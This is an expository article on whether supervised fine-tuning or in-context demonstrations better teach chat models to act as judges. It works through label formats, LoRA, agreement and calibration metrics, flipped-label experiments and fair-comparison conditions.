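# Fine-tuning versus in-context examples for teaching large chat models to judge

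## Judgement tasks and the two ways of teaching them

In a judgement task, a reader evaluates a text or a pair of texts and returns a label, a score or a preference. Examiners, referees and content moderators do this work by hand. Since about 2023, large language models have done a growing share of it, because human ratings are slow and costly to collect. A language model used this way is called a judge. Developers use judges to compare chatbots, filter text and supply the reward signal for training other models.

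An off-the-shelf judge rarely applies exactly the standard its user wants. A user with examples of correct verdicts can teach it that standard in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) continues training the model on the examples, which changes its weights. In-context learning (ICL) puts the examples in the prompt before each new case and leaves the weights unchanged.

Training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. The model handles text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The prompt is all the text it receives, including instructions, examples and the case to be judged. From the prompt, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. A chat model is a language model with further training in following instructions and holding a conversation.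 Unless the prompt asks for an explanation first, its verdict is the next token or two. For example, after a prompt that ends in "Verdict:", the model may give "accept" a probability of 0.8 and "reject" 0.2. Fine-tuning and in-context examples both work by changing these probabilities.

### Labels, scores and preferences

The simplest judgement task is to choose one label from a fixed list, called the label set. *SanSi* (2026) uses a chat model to grade answers from the question-answering model it introduces. The grader sees the question, the known right answers and the new answer, and returns "correct", "partial", "hedged" (several candidates, one of them right) or "wrong". Only "correct" counts in the final tally, so the label set makes more distinctions than the tally uses.

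Other judges give a score. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models rate 300 chatbot responses from 0 to 100. Both used a rubric, which sets out the criteria for the judgement in writing. It covered correctness, instruction following, relevance and completeness, clarity, and writing constraints, and described each band of about twenty points. Nine people rated the same responses.

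A judge can also choose between two items. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, gave the judge a correct and an incorrect response to the same exam question, both from one model, and asked which was better. Such a pair has an objectively right verdict, which usually does not exist when the judge must decide which of two essays reads better.

Researchers call judging pointwise when the judge sees one item at a time and pairwise when it sees two. The two can overlap. For example, with one prompt in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), the judge sees two responses together and scores each from 1 to 9, and the scores determine the preference.

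### Accepting or rejecting an answer

A judge might, for example, check a chatbot's factual answers. It receives a question, a reference answer and the chatbot's answer, and returns "accept" or "reject". Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave eleven language models this task in *Judging the Judges*, using trivia questions and the single-word verdicts "correct" and "incorrect". A string-matching program costs less to run, but it can miss correct answers that are worded differently. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a language-model grader agreed with carefully checked labels on 97.1% of 240 replies, and a matching program agreed on 83.8%.

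*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "answer matching" from judging without a reference answer. A judge with no reference has to work out whether an answer is true, whereas a matcher only has to tell whether it means the same thing as the reference, given the question. Matching is usually much easier, but there are exceptions. If the task is to draw a network that contains a loop, finding the loop is simple, but comparing the drawing with a reference network can be very hard. Matching also doesn't suit translation or summarising, where good outputs may not resemble one another.

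Suppose the user has labelled eight answers. In a prompt, each labelled example is a demonstration, and the whole looks like this:

```
Accept or reject the answer.

Question: Largest planet? | Reference: Jupiter | Answer: Jupiter, by far | Verdict: accept
Question: Capital of Australia? | Reference: Canberra | Answer: Sydney | Verdict: reject
Question: Author of Middlemarch? | Reference: George Eliot | Answer: Mary Ann Evans | Verdict: accept
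Question: Elements in water? | Reference: Hydrogen and oxygen | Answer: Oxygen | Verdict: reject
Question: Year the Berlin Wall fell? | Reference: 1989 | Answer: November 1989 | Verdict: accept
Question: Longest river in France? | Reference: The Loire | Answer: The Loire or the Rhône | Verdict: reject
Question: Boiling point of water at sea level? | Reference: 100 °C | Answer: 212 °F | Verdict: accept
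Question: Painter of Guernica? | Reference: Pablo Picasso | Answer: A Spanish painter | Verdict: reject

Question: Discoverer of penicillin? | Reference: Alexander Fleming | Answer: Fleming | Verdict:
```

The last line is the new case, and the model's continuation is the verdict. To judge the next answer, the user keeps the eight demonstrations and replaces the last line. This is called few-shot prompting when there are a handful of demonstrations and many-shot prompting when there are hundreds or more.

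As a fine-tuning dataset, the same eight examples become eight separate records, each an input with the verdict that the model should learn to produce:

```
{"input": "Accept or reject the answer. Question: Largest planet? | Reference: Jupiter | Answer: Jupiter, by far | Verdict:", "target": "accept"}
{"input": "Accept or reject the answer. Question: Capital of Australia? | Reference: Canberra | Answer: Sydney | Verdict:", "target": "reject"}
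{"input": "Accept or reject the answer. Question: Author of Middlemarch? | Reference: George Eliot | Answer: Mary Ann Evans | Verdict:", "target": "accept"}
{"input": "Accept or reject the answer. Question: Elements in water? | Reference: Hydrogen and oxygen | Answer: Oxygen | Verdict:", "target": "reject"}
{"input": "Accept or reject the answer. Question: Year the Berlin Wall fell? | Reference: 1989 | Answer: November 1989 | Verdict:", "target": "accept"}
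{"input": "Accept or reject the answer. Question: Longest river in France? | Reference: The Loire | Answer: The Loire or the Rhône | Verdict:", "target": "reject"}
{"input": "Accept or reject the answer. Question: Boiling point of water at sea level? | Reference: 100 °C | Answer: 212 °F | Verdict:", "target": "accept"}
{"input": "Accept or reject the answer. Question: Painter of Guernica? | Reference: Pablo Picasso | Answer: A Spanish painter | Verdict:", "target": "reject"}
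```

The training program goes through the file, usually several times, and adjusts the weights after each small batch to make the target verdicts more probable. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) trained its judges with three such passes. After training, the model receives the penicillin question without demonstrations, deliberately in the same layout as the training inputs. *Do Small Models Use the Law You Give Them?* (2026), on legal question answering, built all 2,165 of its training records in the exact form of the prompts the model would later receive.

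Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a great deal of memory. LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which Microsoft researchers introduced in 2021, takes less. It keeps the original weights fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W. The model then computes with W + BA, and training changes only A and B. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. *CODA* (2025) used LoRA at this rank to train a model with 72 billion weights to judge software agents that operate a computer. Its dataset held 4,700 labelled judgements.

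### Zero-shot prompts, rubrics and reinforcement learning

The prompt above would be zero-shot without its eight demonstrations. Given only the instruction "Accept or reject the answer" and a case, the model would have to decide for itself whether a half-right answer passes. A rubric would require the model to accept any answer that means the same as the reference, even with added detail, and to reject one that is incomplete, vaguer than the reference, or a list of candidates. The verdicts in the eight demonstrations follow this rule without stating it.

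Prompts often combine a rubric with demonstrations, which makes their effects hard to separate. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) treats them as separate additions to a bare pairwise prompt. Thakur and colleagues tried two bare prompts of 45 and 58 tokens, one of 245 tokens with guidelines, and one of 301 tokens with guidelines and examples. Only a comparison of the last two prompts isolates the effect of the examples. The reference answer in any of these prompts is not a demonstration, because it belongs to the case being judged and includes no verdict.

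Reinforcement learning changes the weights, as SFT does, but gives the model no target text to copy. The model produces its own verdicts, and training strengthens whatever led to the right ones. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on a good and a bad output for the same input and pushes the model towards the good one.

Supervised fine-tuning can involve more than training on labels. Singh and colleagues report that researchers who fine-tune judges commonly have a teacher model write an explanation and a verdict for each case, then train the judge on the outputs whose verdict matches the label. The labels then serve to filter the training data, and the judge also learns the teacher's way of reasoning. If such a judge is compared with a model whose prompt contains eight verdicts without explanations, the two differ in what they were taught as well as in the teaching method.

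### Measuring a judge

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the human label. It means little without the chance level, which is the score expected from guessing. Random guessing scores 50% with two equally common labels and 25% with four. If people accept 90% of the answers, a judge that accepts every answer scores 90% without distinguishing good answers from bad ones.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It measures agreement between two raters as a share of the agreement that chance leaves open:

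κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and a human each accept 60% of answers and give the same verdict on 80% of them. If their verdicts were independent, they would both accept 36% of answers (0.6 × 0.6) and both reject 16% (0.4 × 0.4), so they would agree on 52% by chance. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.58. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On a widely copied scale, 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial", but its makers based the cut-offs on opinion.

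The correction for chance agreement can be large. Two judges in *ContextAdapt* (2026) gave the same verdict on 90.8% of cases in the main dataset, but their kappa was only 0.45. One verdict was so common that chance alone would have produced about 83% agreement. On a second dataset, the same judges agreed on 83.7% of cases, but their kappa was higher, at 0.49.

Thakur and colleagues prefer a similar measure, Scott's pi, which calculates chance agreement from the two raters' pooled verdicts. Pi and kappa are identical when both raters accept at the same rate, as in the worked case. If the judge instead accepts 80% of answers and the human 60%, with agreement still at 80%, kappa is 0.55 and pi is 0.52. Kappa is higher because it calculates chance agreement from each rater's own acceptance rate, and so penalises the judge's leniency less than pi does.

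Exact agreement is a strict test for scores, so researchers often also report the share of scores within one point, the correlation with human scores, or the average error. Tiwari also reports signed bias, the average amount by which the judge's scores exceed those of the human raters. For one model, it was 23 points out of 100.

Calibration is how closely a judge's confidence matches how often it is right. The confidence may be the probability the model gives to its verdict or a number it writes on request. Expected calibration error groups verdicts into bins by confidence, then averages the gap between each bin's average confidence and its share of right verdicts, weighting each bin by its size. For example, if a judge gives 60 verdicts with 90% confidence and gets 48 right (80%), and gives 40 with 70% confidence and gets 28 right (70%), the error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06. A user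 who wants to send only the doubtful cases to a person needs this error to be low.

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an item because of its place in the prompt. The usual check is to run every pair twice, swapping the responses the second time, and to credit the judge only if it picks the better response both times. A judge that always prefers the first response can score 50% on ordinary accuracy but scores zero on this test, while random guessing scores 25% on average. Some prompts, such as the one in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference*, tell the judge to ignore the order, but only swapping the responses can test whether that instruction worked.

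### When the human raters disagree

Accuracy, kappa and calibration error all treat the human label as the truth. This is nearly harmless for trivia with a reference answer, because Thakur and colleagues' three human raters matched their own majority verdict 98.5% of the time. It can mislead badly on other tasks. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people labelled every conversation turn, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the turns.

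Low agreement among people limits what a test of the judge can reveal. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), the judge agreed with an expert at a kappa of 0.52 on one coding task, and two experts agreed with each other at 0.54, so those labels could hardly show whether another judge was better. The result also depends on which rater the judge is compared with. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), the judge gave exactly the same score as one annotator on 80% of responses and as another on 62%, while the two annotators matched each other on 56%.

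Checking one model against another does not avoid the problem. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), an astronomy pilot, found a kappa of 0.60 between two leading models on labels where two humans reached only 0.17. It proposes using fewer labels, phrasing the criteria as conditions a rater can check, and measuring human agreement before scoring any judge.

Only some disagreement comes from carelessness. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguish slips of attention from real differences in how people read the task and from the effect of a forced choice. In the penicillin case, for example, a rater may find it reasonable either to accept or to reject "Fleming" when the reference is "Alexander Fleming", but has to pick one verdict, and a model may pick the other. Guerdan and colleagues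 propose letting raters mark every verdict they find reasonable. In their test on toxic comments, the usual single-label check selected a judge that performed 34% worse than the one their method selected.

When the labels are also used to teach a judge, the judge can learn one labeller's habit as though it were the rule. None of the eight examples covers surnames. If a ninth did, both SFT and ICL would push the judge towards its verdict, whichever way it went.

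### Spending a label budget

Most people who want a judge have between a few dozen and a few thousand labels, and they must hold some out as a test set. With 100 held-out labels, a measured accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so a user with 150 labels can have a decent test set or a decent teaching set, but not both. The user can put the remaining labels in a prompt, train a model on them, or read through them and write a rubric.

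Existing advice is hard to apply because many comparisons change several things at once. *Verdict* (2025), which describes a software library for building judges, notes that fine-tuned judges with 7 billion weights can perform about as well as leading closed models. This is useful to people with a small computer and a large dataset, but it doesn't establish whether someone with sixty labels and access to a strong chat model should train that model or prompt it, or at what number of labels the answer would change.

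## How examples change a verdict

Fine-tuning changes the probabilities of the label words by updating the model's weights, while in-context learning changes them by putting examples in the prompt, so the two methods differ in what the examples can teach.

### From scores to a verdict

The model derives each token's probability from a number called a logit, using the softmax function. If z(y) is the logit of label y, and the sum runs over the label set, then

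p(y) = exp(z(y)) / Σ exp(z(y′))

A model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but researchers often compare only the probabilities of the labels. Janapati and Ji (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models*, count a response as correct if the first token of the correct label is more probable than the first tokens of the other labels. This is convenient, but it can hide a failure in which the model puts most of its probability on words outside the label set.

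With two labels, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the labels' logits, which equals the log-odds, ln(p(accept) / p(reject)). A verdict with 80% on "accept" and 20% on "reject" has log-odds of ln 4, or about 1.39, and an even split has log-odds of 0. The same change in log-odds shifts the probability far more in a close case than in a clear one. Adding 1 raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but raises 95% only to 98%.

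### One step of fine-tuning

For a single-token verdict, the loss that SFT tries to reduce is the negative log-probability of the correct label:

loss = −ln p(correct label)

The training record also contains the question, the reference and the answer, but those tokens are normally left out of the loss, a practice called masking. Without it, much of the training would teach the model to write trivia questions. *IA2* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2025) defines the loss as a sum over the response tokens alone.

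Suppose the judge gives "accept" a probability of 0.7 and "reject" 0.3, and the right verdict is "reject". The loss is −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. The gradient measures how quickly the loss would rise if each logit rose. For this loss, it equals the probability the model gave a label minus the probability it should have given, which gives 0.7 − 0 = 0.7 for "accept" and 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 for "reject". Training moves against the gradient, so if it could change the logits directly, a step size of 0.5 would lower the "accept" logit by 0.35 and raise the "reject" logit by the same amount. The log-odds of "accept" would fall from 0.85 to 0.15 and its probability from 0.70 to 0.54. The verdict would still be wrong, but a second step would reverse it.

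Fine-tuning can only change the weights that produce the logits. The model uses the same weights for every case, so a change made for one case also shifts its verdicts on others, particularly those it processes in a similar way. These shifts allow training to generalise, but they can also make some verdicts worse.

Repetition matters in fine-tuning because each example's update to the weights has both general and accidental effects. The Sydney example makes the model more likely to reject a wrong city, but also slightly more likely to reject anything about Australia. Over hundreds of varied examples, the accidental effects largely cancel while the general ones accumulate. The updates also shrink as the judge improves. Once it gives the right label a probability of 0.99, the gradient on each logit is only 0.01, so training concentrates on the cases it still gets wrong. With enough repetition,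 the model can learn a rule it did not have before, even one that contradicts the ordinary meaning of the label word, and it keeps that rule when the examples are gone. A single prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so its effect depends on how they already process examples.

The same arithmetic explains two weaknesses of SFT. With eight examples, the effects of accidental features are unlikely to cancel out. If the rejected answers all happen to be short, the judge may learn to reject short answers. A labelling mistake also changes the model most where it was confidently right. If the judge gives the true verdict a probability of 0.99 but the example is labelled with the opposite verdict, the loss is 4.6.

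### What a prompt adds

In-context learning involves no loss and no gradient step. Its effect on a verdict is easiest to see in the log-odds, which split roughly into a part that depends on the case and a part that depends only on the prompt:

log-odds of "accept" = s(case) + b(prompt)

Suppose a judge is grading the answer "Fleming" to the penicillin question, where the reference is "Alexander Fleming". Without demonstrations, the log-odds are −0.3, so the judge gives "accept" a probability of 0.43 and rejects the answer. The user then adds eight demonstrations, six of them accepted, all about dates and temperatures. They raise b, the prompt's part of the log-odds, by 0.8 and leave s unchanged. The log-odds become 0.5, the probability of "accept" rises to 0.62, and the judge accepts the answer, although none of the demonstrations involved surnames. The same shift would move a plainly wrong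 answer from log-odds of −3 to −2.2, and the judge would still reject it with 90% confidence. A lean in the prompt therefore changes verdicts mainly in close cases, which are often the ones the user wanted help with. The balance and order of the demonstrations are common causes of such a lean.

One way to measure b is to run the same prompt with the case left blank. *In-Context Probing* (Amini and Ciaramita, 2023) describes a 2021 method called contextual calibration that does this. Any preference the model still shows must come from the prompt. The method then divides each label's probability by its probability in the blank prompt and rescales the results so they add up to 1. In the penicillin example, the blank prompt would give "accept" 0.69, and the correction would return the probability of "accept" for the actual case to 0.43. But in the paper's tests on three classification tasks,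 the method made results steadier across differently worded instructions on only one.

A correction that only moves the threshold for accepting can't change which cases score higher than others. Gundem, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting In-Context Learning in LLMs Through the Lens of Classical Supervised Learning*, split the gap between a model's log-odds and the correct ones into a shift that is the same for every case and one that varies by case. They illustrate the difference with a two-label judge that is right 30% of the time because it tends to score the wrong cases higher. Moving its threshold raises its accuracy to 50%, no better than guessing. Also multiplying its log-odds by a negative number, which reverses the ranking, raises its accuracy to 80%.

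One method learns a multiplier and a shift for every label except a reference label, by testing prompts made from some of the demonstrations on the others. On a five-label sentiment task with eight demonstrations, it raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from about 25% to 44%. The method used only the labels already in the prompt, so prompting alone had left much of their information unused.

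### Recognising a task and learning one

Examples can also change s, the part that depends on the case, in two ways that researchers distinguish. In task recognition, the model uses the examples to identify which familiar task the user means and which words to answer with. In task learning, it learns a mapping from cases to labels that it did not already have. A model needs only recognition to reject "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, but rejecting a list such as "The Loire or the Rhône" is closer to learning, because another user might accept any list that contains the right answer.

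The distinction grew out of experiments that changed the labels on in-context examples. In 2022, Min and colleagues gave the examples random labels, and accuracy fell only marginally, according to *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (Krishna Kumar, 2025). This suggested that the models mostly needed to see the kind of text and the list of labels, and already knew how to match the two. The experiment couldn't show whether a model can learn a new rule from examples, because random labels contain no rule, and a model would fall back on what it already knew whether or not it could learn one.

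Flipping every label is a sharper test, because positive reviews are then consistently labelled "negative". A model that recognises the task but ignores the flipped labels will get nearly every case wrong when scored against them. Wei and colleagues ran this test in 2023 and found that models the size of GPT-3 could eventually adopt the reversed rule, while smaller ones could not.

More recent work has traced the two processes to different parts of the network. Chat models are transformers, in which components called attention heads combine information from earlier tokens and add the result to the model's running computation. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, scored every head by whether its output favoured the label words as a group (recognition heads) or the correct label over the others (learning heads). They then disabled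 the top 3% of each kind in Llama 3 8B and tested the model on seven datasets with eight demonstrations. Disabling the recognition heads cut the share of responses that used one of the labels from nearly 100% to about 20%. Disabling the learning heads lowered accuracy by about 30 points, but most responses still used one of the labels.

The recognition heads drew heavily on the labels in the demonstrations, while the learning heads drew mainly on the new case. When Yang and colleagues scrambled the letters of the demonstration texts, which left no mapping to learn, disabling the learning heads made little difference. Copying the recognition heads' output into prompts without demonstrations was enough to raise accuracy to about the level reached with eight demonstrations. On these tasks, therefore, examples helped mostly by getting the model to answer with the right words. A chat model whose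 instruction already lists the permitted verdicts needs less of that help, so the value of its demonstrations depends more on whether they can teach a standard.

### Flipped labels in newer models

Krishna Kumar repeated the flipped-label test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights, using up to eight demonstrations. The table gives results, in percentages, for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on four of the eight datasets. The first three columns show accuracy against the true labels.

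| Task | No demonstrations | Eight correct | Eight flipped | Verdicts that followed the flipped rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews (2 labels) | 90.4 | 92.5 | 47.4 | 52.6 |
| Duplicate questions (2 labels) | 40.6 | 78.4 | 71.6 | 28.4 |
| Whether one sentence implies another (3 labels) | 60.9 | 77.6 | 58.9 | 27.0 |
| News topic (4 labels) | 76.0 | 85.6 | 43.9 | 20.8 |

Krishna Kumar concludes that few-shot prompts cannot override the meaning of label words in models of this size. The main evidence is an "override rate" of zero, but no model could score above zero, because the rate counts only verdicts that match both the true label and the flipped one, and those always differ. The last column is more informative, showing that eight flipped examples brought the model about halfway to the reversed rule on film reviews. The effect was still growing. Accuracy on the sentiment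 tasks had dropped by only 5 to 10 points after one flipped example, and by more than 40 after eight.

The results also fit poorly with Krishna Kumar's view that correct demonstrations merely refine what a model already does. The view holds for film reviews, where 90% of the verdicts stayed the same as without demonstrations. But on duplicate questions only 35% stayed the same, and accuracy nearly doubled.

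*Belief Dynamics* offers a formula for what happens as examples accumulate. In that paper, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat the model as weighing an unusual rule against its usual behaviour. After N consistent demonstrations, the log-odds in favour of the unusual rule are

log-odds = b + γN^(1−α)

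Here b is the model's starting preference, which is negative for an unusual rule, and γ is the strength of the evidence. α (between 0 and 1) makes each further example count for less. Suppose b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5. After 4 examples the log-odds are −2, and the model follows the rule 12% of the time. That rate rises to 50% after 16 examples and 88% after 36. Adding examples seems to do almost nothing at first, then works quickly, then levels off. A user who stops at eight may wrongly conclude that the model cannot learn the rule.

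Bigelow and colleagues fitted this curve to the average behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with up to 128 demonstrations. Most of their tests concerned adopted personalities, but one used financial news with flipped sentiment labels. The fitted model also covered direct changes to the network's internal state, and its predictions correlated with held-out results at 0.96. Llama needed far more examples to learn the flipped labels than to adopt the personalities, but it did learn them. The same Llama model was halfway after Krishna Kumar's eight examples, though on a different dataset.

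Other tests had mixed results. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model learned flipped labels to some degree on tasks about understanding a given text, even models with little more than a billion weights. The paper measured gains in performance, which a model can make without following the new rule reliably. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a puzzle in which the model says whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point. With "yes" and "no" swapped, prompting alone did very badly, and fine-tuning did much better. Fine-tuning on prompts that contained demonstrations worked best.

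None of these experiments covers the largest chat models of 2026. Wei and colleagues' finding about size suggests that those models should adopt a reversed rule more easily, and in Bigelow and colleagues' personality tests a 70-billion-parameter Llama needed only a few examples where smaller models often needed more. Few users want reversed labels, and those who do can say so in the instruction, but the experiments still matter because many real standards conflict in places with the model's usual judgement. For example, a quiz organiser who insists on full names wants "Fleming" rejected, while the model is inclined to accept it. The stronger that inclination, the more examples the organiser will need and the stronger the case for fine-tuning.

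### Is in-context learning a hidden form of training?

*Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) describes in-context learning as implicit fine-tuning, in which the demonstrations produce something like gradients and attention applies them to the model. If examples in a prompt had the same effect inside the model as SFT, the choice between the methods would come down to cost and convenience.

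The argument starts from a likeness in the algebra. In a simplified form of attention, each demonstration token i has a key vector k(i), which determines how well it matches the current token, and a value vector v(i), which it contributes. If q is the vector for the current token, the demonstrations together add

Σ v(i) (k(i)·q) = (Σ v(i) k(i)ᵀ) q

The bracket on the right is a matrix built from the demonstrations, and it acts on q as an addition to the weights would. A gradient step on a simple linear model also adds a sum of vector products, each multiplying an example's error by its input. Attention would therefore carry out a gradient step if the values held the errors and the keys held the inputs.

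Small transformers can run gradient descent on linear regression problems. *Context Collapse* (2026) recounts that Akyürek and colleagues proved this and found that models trained on such problems gave outputs closely matching those of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues obtained similar results.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, extended part of the argument to more realistic networks. Let W be the first weight matrix after an attention layer, a the layer's output without the demonstrations, and a + d its output with them. The following change to W has exactly the same effect as the demonstrations:

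ΔW = (W d) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

Multiplying (W + ΔW) by a gives W(a + d), which is what the network computes when the demonstrations are present. ΔW has rank 1, so it resembles the smallest possible LoRA update. Unlike a LoRA update, it differs for every token, and the network never computes it.

The equation is exact, but it does not by itself show that a model learns from its examples. It holds for any prompt and any weights, including those of an untrained network that learns nothing from examples. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that any sequence of weight changes can be written as gradient descent on a suitably chosen loss. The comparison to gradient descent is therefore informative only if that loss is related to the task. They prove that it is for simplified attention with specially chosen weights, and their experiments on linear functions suggest that this holds more widely.

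The evidence from real language models that in-context learning resembles gradient descent is weak. Dai and colleagues measured whether demonstrations and fine-tuning changed a model's attention outputs in similar directions. In *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) found that this measure was flawed and could give two unrelated random changes a similarity of 0.25. With the flaw corrected, the 1.3-billion-weight model scored 0.05 on one sentiment dataset, while an untrained copy scored 0.09. On a second measure, which compares where attention goes, the trained model scored higher than its untrained versions on three of five datasets. Deutch and colleagues also point out that a demonstration can affect a layer only through the layers before it, whereas the gradient for a layer depends on later layers too. A version of gradient descent without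 that dependence resembled in-context learning more closely, but the average similarity was still only 0.17.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the mathematical results concern unusual models. Some results come from models trained only on sequences of regression examples. Others use weights set by hand, with more than 99.99% of the entries in some matrices equal to zero, quite unlike the weights of LLaMA 7B. Shen and colleagues also argue that the order of examples matters in a prompt but not in a gradient step on a whole batch, which averages over them. This argument is weaker for ordinary fine-tuning, which uses small batches and so depends somewhat on order. They therefore also measured order effects for two small-batch training methods on LLaMA 7B, and conclude that in-context learning responds to order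 differently.

The weaker claim, that a prompt acts like a temporary change to the weights, still holds. But users cannot predict from it which verdicts will change, or whether sixty examples in a prompt will teach a model the same standard as training on them.

### Comparing the two methods inside the model

Mishra and colleagues compared fine-tuning and in-context examples more directly, using the same base model and labelled examples for both. They tested Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, and compared the activations (the vectors that each layer passes on) for 100 test cases from several datasets. The activations were fairly similar near the first and last layers but diverged in the middle layers, where the researchers expect the model to process the examples as a set.

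Mishra and colleagues first trained a model to reproduce, without demonstrations in its prompt, the activations it had with them, and then fine-tuned it on the labels as usual. With four labelled film reviews, Qwen3 4B reached 90% accuracy this way, compared with 65% under ordinary SFT and 85% with the same four reviews in its prompt. With so few labels, ordinary SFT had missed something that the model could extract from the same examples in its prompt.

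Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) seems to alter mainly the late layers. In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), a standard similarity score between a 32-billion-weight model before and after SFT stayed above 0.98 through the first 56 layers, then fell to about 0.94 at the last. But high similarity doesn't rule out large changes. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) also found that activations pointed in nearly the same direction before and after SFT, yet the separate features they encode, extracted with a second network trained for that purpose, had changed considerably.

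Janapati and Ji compared the methods by intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways a set of activations varies. They estimated it from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours. For points along a line, the second neighbour is at least twice as far away as the first in about half of cases. On a flat surface, this share falls to about a quarter, and it halves again with each further dimension. Across eight datasets and four models with 7 to 13 billion weights, prompts with five or more demonstrations gave a higher dimension than supervised fine-tuning, which stayed close to the model's level with no examples.

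In this comparison, SFT used 1,000 labels and the prompts used at most 10, so the difference could come from the amount of data as well as the method. The same imbalance affects the accuracy figures. SFT was more accurate on every dataset, scoring 94% to 83% on film reviews but only 50% to 49% on common-sense questions. Janapati and Ji also report that a 2024 study of exam questions by Doimo and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with SFT generally giving the higher dimension. Even if studies agreed on which method gives the higher dimension, that would not show which one judges better, because in Janapati and Ji's tests SFT had the lower dimension but the higher accuracy.

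## How many labels each method needs

Janapati and Ji used a different number of labels for each method, so their results don't show which method makes better use of the same labels. Answering that requires changing only the method, but most early comparisons also changed the model.

### What a fair comparison holds equal

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for comparing the two methods. First, the task must be defined precisely, so that the training and test cases belong to the same task. Second, both methods must use the same labelled examples and test cases, and each should run with its best settings. Third, the score must mean the same thing for both methods. The accuracy of a judge's verdicts meets this condition, but raw probabilities do not, because a long prompt and a weight update each shift them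 for reasons unrelated to skill.

Both methods should also use the same model. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation*, by Bornschein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, reports results for both methods on 23 reasoning tasks with about 150 labels each. Fine-tuning beat prompting by 13.1 points when both used a model with 2 billion weights, and by 8.4 points when both used one with 27 billion. But comparing the small model fine-tuned (50.7%) with the large model prompted (64.2%) would make prompting look better by 13.5 points.

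The mismatched comparison is still useful to people who can fine-tune only a small model, either because they lack the hardware for a large one or because its owner doesn't allow training. Their choice is between a small trained model and a large prompted one, so the 13.5-point difference is the right number for them, though it doesn't show that prompting is the better method.

Tuning effort is harder to equalise. Training has settings (hyperparameters) such as the step size and the number of passes over the data (epochs). Ghosh and colleagues point out that some results favouring prompting came from comparisons with models trained for one to five passes. In their own experiments, the best number of passes varied widely, with a median of 7.5 for Llama 2 models and 37 for Llama 3. Prompting also has settings, including the wording and the number of demonstrations, and a study that tries only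 one prompt may underestimate how well prompting works.

A method's label count should include every label used to choose its settings. A researcher who trains on 16 examples, saves the model at intervals and keeps the version that scores best on 1,000 labelled cases has used 1,016 labels.

### The dispute over small label budgets

In *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022) argued that fine-tuning is the better choice even with a few dozen labels, when most researchers still regarded prompting as the natural choice. They fine-tuned T0, an 11-billion-weight model, on 20 to 70 examples per task and compared it with GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights and received examples in its prompt. Their method, T-Few, keeps the original weights fixed and learns a few vectors that scale the model's internal activations.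 It also adds a loss term that lowers the probability of wrong labels. Across nine datasets, median accuracy was 72.4% for T-Few and 66.6% for GPT-3.

The smaller model, T0, had an advantage because it had already trained on a large mixture of tasks rewritten as prompts. With no examples, it scored 66.9% on the nine datasets, which matched GPT-3. Fine-tuning on the 20 to 70 labels added 5.5 points, which is a fairer measure of what fine-tuning achieved than the comparison with GPT-3. There is no matching gain for prompting, because adding demonstrations to T0's prompt lowered its score.

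The recipe's additions to ordinary fine-tuning also mattered. Removing them lowered the score by 1.6 to 4.1 points, depending on which ones Liu and colleagues removed. They had chosen those additions by testing a smaller T0 on the same nine datasets, so their results on RAFT, a set of 11 practical classification tasks, are cleaner evidence. RAFT offers 50 labels per task and keeps its test labels secret, and they applied their recipe there without adjusting it. T-Few scored 75.8%, compared with 62.7% for GPT-3 and 73.5% for a human baseline.

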